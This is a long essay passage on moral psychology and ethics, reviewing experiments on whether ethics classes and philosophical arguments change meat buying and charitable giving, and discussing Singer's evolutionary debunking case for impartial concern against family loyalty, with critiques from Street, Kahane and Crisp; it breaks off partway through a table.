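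In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. The other read Singer's case for giving to the poor. Each group discussed its article for fifty minutes and received a link to an optional video. A week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group.

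The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals than snacks. In a follow-up, they taught the Rachels article to another 730 students and showed half of them a film with footage from factory farms. They had receipts for only 113 of these students and compared them with 226 others who had not taken the classes. The table gives the share of these larger purchases that contained meat.

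| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, charity class | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| First study, meat class | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Follow-up, no class | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Follow-up, meat class without film | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Follow-up, meat class with film | 51.4% | 36.7% |

Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. In the first study, students in the meat classes made about one-eighth fewer meat purchases, and the reduction lasted at least several weeks. Almost everyone who changed ate a little less meat rather than giving it up, and the researchers could identify only one student who seemed to have become a vegetarian.

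The evidence has several weaknesses. Assignment to groups was only partly random, and in the first study every teaching assistant who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. In the follow-up, most of the assistants ate meat, and their students reduced their meat purchases about as much as the others did, so the students weren't simply copying a vegetarian teacher. As a more controlled test, the researchers in the first study also mailed every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but only a third used it, and 10 percent of each group bought a meal without meat.

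It is harder to say how much of the change came from reasoning. Students' opinions shifted as much without the film as with it, and in the classes without it, agreement rose from 37 to 56 percent. Their purchases seem to have fallen further with the film, and among the larger purchases the fall without it was too small to distinguish from chance. Reading and discussion may therefore be enough to change students' opinions, while pictures of suffering may have more effect on their purchases, but this is only a guess because there were receipts for only about fifty students in each condition.

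Students' opinions were also weakly related to their purchases. In the first study, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in how often they bought meat. Classmates may also influence students' choices. At the end of each follow-up class, students could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Five percent pledged in one section and 79 percent in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

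The evidence on how long such changes last is conflicting. Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran a similar trial with 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Half the classes heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on their own health, and the other half heard about economic inequality. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues read the results, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent among students who had heard about meat, and drifted back by the end of the year. Jalil and colleagues reported in 2023 that a reduction relative to the control group lasted three years. Either way, students who eat less meat for the climate or their health haven't necessarily come to care more about animals.

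Students who take philosophy in southern California may also be unusually receptive. Seth Green and colleagues (2025) pooled 112 attempts to reduce people's consumption of meat and other animal products, from 41 studies with about 87,000 participants. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). The attempts included changes to menus as well as persuasion.

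### Arguments for giving to strangers

Awkwardly for Singer, students in the charity classes who had read his article were less inclined than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They averaged −0.33 on a scale from −3 to +3, while the meat group averaged +0.04. Some may have resented the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up. The researchers didn't measure whether these students gave anything to charity.

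Schwitzgebel had also tried several times, without success, to write philosophical arguments that would make people donate more. In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) compared arguments with a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations. The story raised donations more reliably, apparently because it engaged readers' emotions.

To test whether his own writing was the problem, Schwitzgebel and the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000 for a fairly dry argument that would raise donations. Schwitzgebel describes the contest in Nautilus. It drew about a hundred entries, and about 2,500 online participants each read one of 20 selected arguments. Each participant had a 10 percent chance of a $10 bonus and decided in advance how much of it to give to charity. The researchers then tested the five most successful arguments on new participants,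 about 335 for each. Those who read a passage from a school science text gave $2.58 on average, while the averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98.

The winning argument, by Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer, was about trachoma, an infection that blinds children. A $25 donation can prevent one case. Singer and Lindauer ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight, and suggest $25,000 or more. They then argue that the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of the reader's own child.

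*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, a preprint by Kirstan Brodie, Schwitzgebel and two colleagues, reports that five promising arguments raised donations by about $1 on average. Judging by the sample size, this is probably the second round of the contest, so it would not be independent confirmation. Brodie and colleagues also tested 90 of the submitted arguments on 8,982 people. Arguments did better if they mentioned children, described a specific benefit, or emphasized that a small sum could do a great deal of good, and worse if they appealed to the reader's self-interest.

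It is less clear whether telling people that everyone counts equally, which is Singer's own principle, makes them more generous. In an early analysis of the same data, The Splintered Mind's *what types of argument convince people* (2024) ranked appeals to equality first, with average donations of $3.99 against $3.39. But only four arguments made such an appeal, and the preprint lists the equivalence of persons among the features that predicted donations less well.

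Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) compared an argument with an emotional appeal in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. Their sample of 975 American adults roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a charity working on global poverty. Some read an argument based on Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom almost anybody would save. They also read that people evolved in small groups that were suspicious of outsiders, but that "we don't have to act that way". Others read about Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donors had helped. Participants who read nothing gave $35.66 on average, those who read the argument $41.83, and those who read about Aisha $45.51. Combining the appeals did not reliably raise more money than using only one.

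The gain from the argument is only just distinguishable from chance. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. If their main test had counted differences in both directions, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be about 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold.

None of these comparisons isolates reasoning. Readers of the trachoma argument, unlike readers of a science text, also learn that $25 can save a person's sight. That fact alone might account for much of the difference. A cleaner test would give both groups the same facts about the disease and the cost of treating it, but give only one group the comparison with their own child.

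### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) tested a method of reasoning, the veil of ignorance, instead of a particular argument. Philosophers and economists devised it for judging how to organize a society. A person using it decides what she would want if she did not know which of the people affected she would be. The method resembles Singer's way of weighing interests, in which the person deciding imagines living everyone's life in turn.

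Suppose a donation could cure one person at home or two people abroad. Behind a "veil of ignorance", where you are equally likely to be any of the three, even a selfish person would send the money abroad, because that gives a two in three chance of being cured. In seven experiments with 6,261 participants, people first answered a question of this kind and then faced the same choice in its ordinary form. They were more likely to choose the greater good than people who had not done the exercise. Approval of pushing one person to his death to save five rose from about a quarter of participants to more than a third, and participants more often gave real money to the more effective of two charities. Simply asking people to take the perspective of others did not have this effect.

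This is the best experimental support for Singer's claim that impartial reasoning changes moral judgments, because the exercise supplies no new facts and no moving story. But the experimenters decide who stands behind the veil, so the exercise leads participants to weigh those people more equally but doesn't lead them to discover that foreigners or animals belong there too. Participants also answered two similar questions within minutes of each other and may have wanted their answers to match. Outside the laboratory, mentioning the method may not be enough. Eight of the 90 arguments for giving asked readers to imagine themselves behind a veil or in another's place, and according to The Splintered Mind they raised no more money than the others.

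### Empathy and outsiders

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues against the view that feeling widens concern better than reasoning does. By empathy he means feeling what one believes another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight that shows one person vividly, leaves everybody else in the dark, and usually falls on people who are near, attractive or similar to ourselves. Nobody can feel the pain of a million people at once. Bloom recommends compassion guided by reasoning, which means caring about people's welfare without having to share their feelings.

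One of his examples is an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to listen objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings. Empathy made participants more generous to Sheri at the expense of children they hadn't heard about.

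Another common example is in doubt. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more to Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, than to millions of hungry people described in statistics, and that adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced what they gave. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with about a thousand participants, they found no advantage for the single girl. The claim that stories move people to give and statistics don't depends on this result, though Bloom's case against relying on empathy does not.

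Perspective-taking, or imagining how things look to someone else, can sometimes improve attitudes to outsiders. In 1997 Batson and colleagues asked people to imagine the feelings of one member of a stigmatized group, such as a young woman with AIDS, and their attitudes to the whole group improved. When the person was a convicted murderer, attitudes to murderers hardly changed at first, but they were more favourable when a caller asked about them a week or two later. Murderers rank near the bottom of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, so this is an unusually hard case.

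David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a trial in Miami in which canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to remember a time when somebody had judged them for being different. Prejudice fell by more than American hostility to gay people had fallen between 1998 and 2012, and the change lasted at least three months. Broockman and Kalla had earlier tried to extend a 2014 *Science* study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, which reported that a single talk with a gay canvasser made voters lastingly more favourable to same-sex marriage. They found irregularities in LaCour's data, and the journal retracted the paper.

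The effect of the conversation with voters about transgender people lasted longer than the effect of almost any argument tested in an experiment, and the conversation involved both feeling and reasoning. A voter who remembers being judged and then sees that transgender people are judged too is comparing two cases. In later trials, Kalla and Broockman found that hearing about an outsider's experiences worked most reliably. In 25 experiments reported in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley also found that imagining another person's point of view did not help participants judge what that person thought, while asking the person did.

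Feelings unrelated to sympathy, such as awe, may also widen people's concern. Song, Klebl and Bastian (2023), in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, had people watch videos of storms or a virtual-reality view of the Earth from space. Those who felt part of something larger reported more concern for a wide range of beings. The researchers measured this concern only by questionnaire and only immediately afterwards, and questionnaire answers change easily. For example, earlier experimenters found that people include more beings when they cross out those that don't deserve concern than when they pick out those that do.

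### Effective altruists and kidney donors

Some people already act on the kind of concern Singer recommends. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and often cite Singer as an inspiration, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 ordinary adults. Both groups of altruists had wider moral circles than the ordinary adults and agreed more strongly that people should help wherever the benefit is greatest, regardless of who receives it. The effective altruists agreed most strongly, and they were also more willing than the others to accept harm to a few people for the sake of many.

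The survey doesn't show that arguments gave effective altruists their wide concern, because the researchers presented no arguments and surveyed people only after they had become altruists. People who already cared about distant strangers may have looked for a philosophy that justified that concern. The movement also requires a commitment to impartiality, so its members' high impartiality scores reflect how they came to be in the sample. Members may also have learned from one another what a good effective altruist believes.

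The organ donors make it even less certain that reasoning widens people's moral circles. They had wide moral circles too, and had made a greater physical sacrifice than most effective altruists ever will, without any shared doctrine. Earlier research found that such donors tend to have unusually strong empathy, whereas effective altruists rely more on deliberate reasoning. So people may come to care about strangers in more than one way, and Bloom's warning about empathy doesn't hold for everyone who has a lot of it.

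The results for loyalty also differed from what the psychologists expected. In all three groups, people who put more weight on loyalty to family were less inclined to help impartially and effectively, while people who put more weight on loyalty to their group were more inclined to do so. Law and colleagues suggest that some people may have a more inclusive idea of their group. This explanation is appealing because it would mean that a narrow attachment can grow, but the survey can't show that anyone's loyalty grew.

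### How much argument does, and how it does it

In the experiments that found a change in behaviour, arguments moved the average by about an eighth to one half of a standard deviation. The meat classes without a film had effects at or below the bottom of this range. The trachoma argument had the largest effect, but it was the best of about a hundred entries and asked people to give up part of a bonus that nine in ten of them would never receive. Opinions moved more, by 14 to 19 percentage points on the ethics of factory farming. In the donation experiments, people decided how much to give within minutes of reading, so the results don't show whether they gave anything the following month. A philosophy teacher commented on the blog The Splintered Mind that several of his students had started giving after reading Singer on famine, but that those he followed up with had stopped once the semester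 ended.

The trachoma argument extends readers' love for their own child to children abroad, without requiring them to love their own child any less. A parent who would pay $25,000 to save her own child's sight, and who cares a thousandth as much about a child abroad, already has reason to pay $25 to save that child's. The ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi recommended this kind of reasoning, in which people notice how they respond to somebody close and then see that distant cases are similar. Schwitzgebel asked a graduate student to find the arguments of this kind among the 90 submissions. The student found six, which raised $3.85 on average, compared with $3.38 for the rest. This evidence is promising but weak, because the student sorted the arguments after the experiment, and one of the six, the most successful of all 90, had many other features that seemed to raise donations.

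The pond argument in Lindauer's experiment starts the same way, with a child whom the reader would rescue. It then attributes people's stronger concern for nearby children to a leftover from life in small groups, which readers should overrule. This argument also raised donations, but the experiment can't show which part of the argument was responsible. Its readers reported about as much sympathy for the children as people who had read nothing, with average scores of 4.07 and 4.09. They felt slightly closer to children in poverty, but that difference could easily be chance. If the argument worked, it probably led people to act on a concern they already had.

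This favours the view that reasoning extends evolved values rather than overriding them, at least for the small sacrifices that experimenters can ask for. Participants gave up a few dollars or a chicken sandwich, and never had to put a stranger ahead of their own family. To test overriding, an experiment would have to ask parents to take something that matters from their own child for the sake of a stranger's child.

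## Does evolution discredit partial loyalties and spare impartial concern?

The remark about life in small groups in Singer's pond argument is an example of debunking, which casts doubt on a belief by showing that its cause had nothing to do with its truth. If a man learns that he thinks his guru is wise only because the guru's followers kept him awake for a week and repeated it, he loses his justification for the belief. The guru might still be wise, since debunking a belief doesn't show that it is false. Singer needs a debunking argument that weakens people's trust in favouring kin and group without also weakening the case for equal consideration of interests.

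### Singer's lever

People usually criticize one moral judgment by appealing to another, but they can't criticize all their moral judgments at once this way. In 1981 Singer proposed using science instead, because an account of where moral judgments come from lies outside ethics. His main example was the preference for "our own". Nearly every society has thought that people owe more to their families than to strangers, and somebody might take this agreement as evidence of a self-evident moral truth. Singer argued that if kin selection explains the agreement, the belief loses credibility.

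Singer treated cultural beliefs in the same way. Western morality draws a sharp line between killing any human being and killing any animal. He traced this distinction to the Jewish and Christian teaching that God made only humans in his image, and thought that people who reject the teaching should reconsider the distinction.

Singer also saw that this method might "discredit too much". If biology or culture could explain every moral principle, the method would discredit them all equally. People would still have to decide what to do, so they would need some principles and might as well keep the ones they had. Debunking can favour one principle over another only if at least one has a rational basis. In 1981 Singer thought that equal consideration had such a basis, because his elimination argument had ruled out its rivals. When he withdrew that argument, the claim that debunking spares equal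 consideration needed new support.

### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

Some of that support came from experiments by Joshua Greene, which Singer described in his 2011 afterword. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Most people say they should throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger with a heavy backpack off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people say this is wrong. Some philosophers tried to justify both answers by suggesting that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while the death on the side track is only a by-product. This principle doesn't fit a third version, in which the side track loops back towards the five and only the body of a man asleep on it will stop the trolley. Most people still approve of throwing the switch, even though this also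 uses the man as a means.

Greene suspected that the cases feel different. He and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they made these judgments and found more activity in areas associated with emotion for "personal" cases such as the footbridge than for impersonal ones such as the switch. The minority who approved of pushing the stranger showed more activity in areas associated with cognition. Singer argued that, because people could kill one another only at close quarters for most of human history, they evolved a strong aversion to killing by hitting, strangling or pushing, but not to killing by flipping a switch. Singer asked why it should matter morally that one way of killing was available a million years ago and another only for the last two centuries.

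A critic can object that preferring one death to five is also an intuition. Singer replied that selection is unlikely to have produced this preference without help from reasoning, because humans did not evolve a general love of mankind. He is right about strangers, but Hamilton's rule easily explains why someone would rather lose one brother than five. The preference for fewer deaths may therefore have begun within the family, and reasoning may only have extended it to strangers.

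The argument depends little on the brain scans. They show that emotion accompanies one verdict, but this doesn't make the verdict mistaken, since emotion presumably also accompanies the verdict that torturing children is wrong. Singer acknowledged that critics had questioned the results and that Greene's data alone can't prove any moral view right or wrong. The argument needs the further judgment that killing someone up close is no worse than killing from a distance, which people can reach without brain scans. The experiments also don't test loyalty, because everyone in the story is a stranger.

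### Singer's change of mind about moral truth

If natural selection shaped a moral belief without regard to its truth, that counts against the belief only if there are moral truths. By 2011 Singer thought that Mackie's doubts about objective values would leave ethics with only people's own preferences. He was reluctant to accept this, so he was much more open to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody wants or feels.

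Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* influenced Peter Singer. The logical positivists, who dominated English-language philosophy from the 1930s, held that every truth either follows from the meanings of words or can be checked by experience. Moral claims that give real guidance do neither. Parfit answered that the same standard rules out claims that hardly anyone would give up, such as that people have decisive reason to accept the conclusion of a valid argument with true premises.

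Parfit also had an answer to Mackie, who couldn't see how a fact could motivate people regardless of their desires. Parfit held that a fact can give people a reason to act without motivating them. In Singer's example, someone about to spend a month on an island without a dentist notices the first signs of a toothache. Seeing a dentist today would cause an hour of mild discomfort but prevent a month of agony. He has a reason to go, but he isn't moved by it because he cares only about today's discomfort. Similarly, a person who is indifferent to strangers may have a reason to help them.

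Singer hoped that moral truths would let people distinguish their evolved responses from the reasons that all rational, sentient beings would have, including those that evolved very differently.

### The 2012 argument

Singer developed this hope with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. They started from a problem that Sidgwick had left unsolved. Sidgwick found two principles equally credible: that people should pursue their own good, and that they should pursue the good of all. As Hauskeller (2015) explains, reason then gives no answer when the two conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, claim that the conflict can be resolved in favour of impartiality. They call the impartial principle universal benevolence. It holds that one individual's good matters no more than another's, when viewed impartially. Their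 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If evolution, or any other process that doesn't track truth, explains a moral intuition well, people have no reason to trust that intuition.
2. Natural selection explains well why people think they have special reason to favour themselves and their kin.
3. Selection does not explain belief in universal benevolence, because people who acted on it would leave fewer descendants.
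4. The likeliest source of that belief is reason, which selection favoured for its general usefulness and which also leads people to truths that don't help them survive.
5. Evolution therefore discredits egoism and partiality but not universal benevolence.

To see why the third premise is plausible, suppose a mother gathers 20 units of food a day in a band with 20 children, two of whom are hers. If she feeds all the children equally, her own two get 2 units between them. A neighbour who gathers the same amount but feeds only his own two children gives them 20 units.

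The argument has a gap concerning egoism. Selection should have worked against pure egoism too, since a mother who cared only about herself would let her infants starve. Selection favours concern for kin, with some bias towards oneself. The second premise therefore works better against the family loyalties that Singer's expanding circle is supposed to outgrow than against Sidgwick's egoist. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a short paper with the same title as the 2012 one, concludes that egoism can resist debunking at least as well as universal benevolence. He had already said in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (2016) that the two principles were equally vulnerable. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) returned to the question in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, their reply to Crisp and other critics. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's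 Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking as well.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that other completely impartial views may escape debunking equally well. One example is a principle that gives priority to whoever is worst off, regardless of whose child that person is.

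### Can reflection remove what evolution put in?

The 2012 paper responded to the philosopher Sharon Street, who in 2006 used evolution to argue against moral realism as a whole. Street offered realists a choice. They can say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, in which case it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people's evolved values were correct. Or they can say that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this second option is bad science, because evolutionary theory can explain why people value their children without mentioning any moral truth. According to Aubé Beaudoin's *La réponse naturelle* (2015), de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept the first option. They deny the coincidence because they think people reach universal benevolence by reason.

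Street had anticipated the appeal to reason. She argued that people can assess a value only by relying on other values they hold. A woman who wonders whether she may favour her daughter, for example, will consult her sense of fairness, her gratitude to those who have helped her and her belief that suffering is bad. If selection shaped all of these, reflection will make them more consistent but not more accurate.

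The best reply is an analogy with mathematics. Selection gave people the ability to count, yet nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. But counting hunters helped people survive because the counts were correct, whereas the truth of universal benevolence would not have helped anyone survive. The analogy therefore helps Singer only if reason can find axioms in ethics as it does in arithmetic, and he has not shown that it can. Crisp adds that egoists can use the same analogy.

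Street thought it absurd to conclude that nobody knows right from wrong, and rejected moral realism instead. She held that values depend on the attitudes of those who have them. If she is right, there is no independent moral truth that selection could have led people away from, so its influence on their values does not by itself discredit either family loyalty or impartial concern.

### The belief that suffering is bad

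Street argues that evolution threatens all of a realist's values equally. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, shows that Singer has a problem even if the 2012 argument is right. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. Singer says it consists of happiness and freedom from suffering, yet evolution explains the belief that pain is bad more easily than almost any other moral belief. Kahane quotes Street's remark that a creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants.

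Singer therefore faces a dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. Universal benevolence would then mean only that people should impartially promote whatever is good for individuals, if anything is. If an evolutionary explanation doesn't discredit the belief about suffering, it doesn't discredit partiality either.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had noticed part of this problem. They replied that if evolution debunks every theory of well-being, it gives no reason to prefer one theory to another, and doesn't show that all of them are false. Kahane objects that people who discover they have all been brainwashed into admiring a cult leader can't just go back to arguing about why he is so great. He adds that evolution wouldn't discredit every theory equally, since it has little to do with, for example, the belief that the best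 life consists of celibate communion with God. Removing all evolutionary influence from ethics might therefore lead to a utilitarianism that ignores pain and maximizes prayer.

Kahane considers several ways out, and in each case a defender of family loyalty can use the same exit:

- *Reason independently confirms that pain is bad.* Many people say that reflection confirms their duties to their children just as firmly.
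- *The belief is true because pain really is bad.* The philosopher Knut Skarsaune points out that if pain is bad, selection led people to the truth when it made them avoid pain. This reply assumes that pain is bad, and a parent can equally assume that she owes more to her own children.
- *There is no moral truth for selection to miss.* This removes the threat to both beliefs, but it also removes the support for a strictly impartial morality, because most people's attitudes are partial. Kahane reports that Singer once told him he would be inclined to accept some form of this view if he had no better answer to Street.

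### Impartial norms have causes too

The first premise of the 2012 argument covers any process that doesn't track truth, including social ones. Kahane warns that belief in universal benevolence may turn out to have a useful social function. Sauer and colleagues report that some researchers think nobody can understand moral change without cultural evolution, the process by which societies' norms spread and compete. If a trading town whose merchants deal honestly with strangers grows faster than its neighbours, its norms will spread whether or not they are true. Henrich's finding that populations with more trade share money more fairly fits this account.

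Singer's method of questioning beliefs by their origins also applies to his own principle of impartiality. He doubts the special sanctity of human life because it is a legacy of Jewish and Christian scripture. But some of his evidence that reason leads people to impartiality, including Jesus's version of the Golden Rule, comes from the same scriptures. If a religious origin discredits the sanctity of human life, it should at least raise questions about impartiality.

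Singer could answer that social usefulness explains only a mild impartiality, such as honesty in the market or equal treatment of fellow citizens. His principle tells people to give money to famine victims abroad until the sacrifice begins to match the benefit, and no society needs its members to believe that. This is a good point, since he observes that very few philosophers have taken impartiality to its logical conclusion. But it means that the agreement he found among moral teachers is on something milder. Crisp notes that traditions such as Judaism and Confucianism base their principles of kindness on roles and reciprocity, and are very far from utilitarianism. An egoist could also point out that these traditions permit some self-love.

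### The best case for Singer's side

Singer's defenders could say that pain is a special case because people feel that it is bad, rather than inferring it or learning it from their parents. Kahane replies that a person can know exactly how a pain feels without thereby perceiving that it is objectively bad. The feeling also gives no direct evidence about anyone else's pain, and universal benevolence requires that everyone's pain matter.

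A stronger defence starts from Darwin's suggestion that if people lived like hive-bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick answered that this may cast doubt on everyday moral rules but not on the abstract principle of benevolence. On this view, duties to family depend on how a species happens to breed, while any creature that can suffer has some aversion to suffering. The belief that suffering is bad is therefore less of an evolutionary accident than the belief that mothers should cherish their daughters. But partiality isn't entirely an accident either. Hamilton's rule applies to bees as well as people, so some preference for relatives would probably evolve on other planets too.

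Crisp offers the most persuasive reason for treating the two kinds of belief differently, though he once defended egoism as the equal of universal benevolence. He imagines a choice between two outcomes that are alike in every way, including any injustice they involve, except that one contains more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier one. When the outcomes instead differ only in whether he or some other innocent person does better, he is more inclined to suspect that evolution explains his preference for himself. He also imagines two planets. On one, rational beings sacrifice value for no reason, and on the other, they put no weight on whether a benefit goes to themselves. The first planet's inhabitants seem to him less rational.

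Crisp can accept that both preferences have evolutionary causes because he compares how well they hold up when people think about them carefully. The evolutionary explanation only adds to a doubt that reflection has already raised. But the argument gives Singer less support than he needs. Crisp's principle is that more happiness is better when other things are equal, so a parent's tie to her child can outweigh it. Sidgwick claimed that it is "certainly not" self-evident that people owe more to their own children, and Crisp strongly suspects that most rational people would disagree. He also thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally competent colleagues should suspend judgment about which of them is right.

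### What an extended value inherits

Kahane's dilemma also affects anyone who widens concern by extending a value they already have, as the trachoma argument does. Suppose a mother who reads that argument is 90 percent confident that her child's welfare really matters, and 80 percent confident that if it does, a distant child's does too. If she has no other reason to care about the distant child, the argument can make her only 72 percent confident (0.9 × 0.8) that the distant child's welfare matters. If she then learns about kin selection and becomes only 50 percent confident that her own child's welfare really matters, her confidence that the distant child's does falls to 40 percent.

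Kin selection made parents care about their children, and care about them more than about others, so it explains both a parent's belief that her child's suffering is bad and her belief that it matters more than other children's. The evolutionary explanation alone therefore doesn't show which belief she should keep. To keep only the first, she needs a separate reason to think that a child's suffering matters whoever the parents are. With that reason, she can question the extra weight she gives her own child without doubting that all children matter. If her concern for distant children rests only on her love for her own, any doubt that evolution casts on that love also applies to that concern.

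## Does reflection generalize evolved values or purge them?

A mother who reads about a child going blind abroad may begin to care about that child while loving her own as much as before. Reflection has then generalized her value, because she keeps it and extends it to others. Or she may decide that her special love was an accident of kin selection and that only the welfare of children in general ever mattered. Reflection has then purged the value, because she no longer holds it for its own sake, though she might still find it useful as a means to something else, such as getting children looked after.

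Singer describes reflection both generalizing evolved values and purging them in the same book. In his fourth chapter, he says that the French revolutionaries' ideal of fraternity neatly conveyed the idea of extending to all mankind the concern people ordinarily feel only for their kin. But in his sixth chapter, he imagines people discarding every principle that has a debunking explanation. They would then discard special concern for a brother too.

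Singer argues that resisting our genes through sympathy may "lengthen the leash on which our genes have us" but will never break it, because sympathy itself has a genetic basis. Only reasoning can break it. On the next page, however, he recommends schemes in which people in rich countries become foster parents to a poor child abroad. They receive a photograph and exchange letters with the child, so the schemes draw on the desires behind kin altruism and raise money that impersonal appeals don't. Singer admits that the money might do more good elsewhere. But if a foster parent's dollar did only 80 percent as much good as a dollar sent where the need is greatest, and foster parents gave twice as much, the poor would still get 60 percent more benefit (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). That is a reason to extend evolved feelings, even if doing so only lengthens the leash.

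### Godwin's archbishop

Singer cites the English anarchist William Godwin as a philosopher who took impartiality to its logical conclusion. In his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, Godwin imagined a fire in which you have time to rescue either Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai and a famous author, or Fénelon's valet, who is your father. Godwin chose Fénelon because Fénelon's books bring wisdom and joy to thousands. He asked what "magic" in the pronoun "my" could entitle anyone to overrule impartial truth.

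The example combines two questions, whether a father counts for more than other people and how much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fénelon and the valet would each get 5,000 units of good from the rest of their lives, and that 10,000 future readers would each gain 1 unit from Fénelon's books. Rescuing Fénelon then does 15,000 units of good and rescuing the valet does 5,000, so an impartial rescuer saves Fénelon. If the valet is her father and she counts his good double, she still saves Fénelon, because 10,000 is less than 15,000. If she counts it ten times over, she saves her father unless Fénelon would have more than 45,000 readers. Two people can therefore disagree about Godwin's verdict even if both think that the readers count and that fathers have a special claim.

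A few years later, the clergyman Samuel Parr denounced the book, and Godwin revised his position. He admitted that people would scarcely blame someone who saved his father, because filial affection is "pregnant with a thousand good and commendable actions" and is the sign of a virtuous nature. Singer points out that Godwin still thought it better to save Fénelon, and only added that a good person might fail to do so. Godwin now treated affection for one's father as a useful trait rather than a prejudice.

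### What Singer clears away and what he brings back

Singer separates two questions that Godwin's fire example combines: what an individual ought to do, and what code a society ought to teach. He answers the first as Godwin originally did. If the archbishop's books really will bring joy to thousands, and the father's life matters only to himself and his child, the child ought to save the archbishop.

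On the second question, he compares moralists with the first professional town planners. They found that cities had grown without an overall design, and they persuaded politicians to pull whole areas down. They built apartment towers on wide lawns and separated homes from businesses. People then cut across the lawns and churned them into mud. There was no corner shop within walking distance, and the business districts were deserted and dangerous in the evenings. The next generation of planners talked less about clearing and more about preserving.

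Singer concludes that a code for human beings should make use of tendencies they already have. He gives several reasons for keeping ordinary rules:

- Families who feed their children and nurse their sick do out of affection what would otherwise take an expensive and impersonal bureaucracy.
- A code that told everyone to promote the good of all without limit would suit saints, and most other people would dismiss it.
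- People who weigh up consequences case by case tend to bend the result in their own favour, or get it wrong when they are tired and angry. Chester Bowles, an official in the Kennedy administration, saw this danger in the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.
- A doctor who lies whenever a lie would be kind can't comfort anybody, because her patients have no reason to believe her.

Some inherited rules fail this examination. Singer calls them relics of evolutionary and cultural history, which people can discard without loss. He keeps the others, including family loyalty, but he judges them by how well they serve everyone's interests and thinks people should break them in unusual cases. He has therefore purged family loyalty as a final value, though he keeps it as a rule.

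Family loyalty serves this purpose well only if parents don't think of it as a means to that purpose. Trivers suggested that people prefer partners who care about them, since someone who helps out of calculation may stop when the calculation changes. A child has even more reason to want a parent who cares in this way. So the code depends on parents loving their children for the children's own sake, but its justification, which any parent can read, treats that love as a means.

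Singer meets a similar difficulty over lying. He thinks it may be right for a professor to give a depressed student a better grade than the work deserves, but wrong to recommend this publicly, because the student would know that the grade meant nothing. Singer notes that he is a professor and has just published that recommendation. He sees only an air of paradox here, because the advice may still be correct. But the professor has to mislead only one student, whereas the public would have to stay unaware of why the code requires them to love their families.

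### Scope, weight, role and presence

"Generalize" and "purge" are too coarse to describe all the ways reflection can change a value. Someone who reflects on a value can change who it covers, how much each of them counts relative to the others, or whether she holds it for its own sake or as a means. She can also give it up altogether.

In this example with invented numbers, a parent has 100 units of help to share among her child, a neighbour and a stranger, who have equal needs. She gives the child a weight of 1, the neighbour 0.5 and the stranger 0.1. She shares the units in proportion to these weights, which would be her best choice if every doubling of a person's share did them the same amount of good. The weights add up to 1.6, so the child gets 100 × 1/1.6 = 62.5 units. The table compares this division with three others.

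| How she divides the 100 units | Child | Neighbour | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger outside the circle | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
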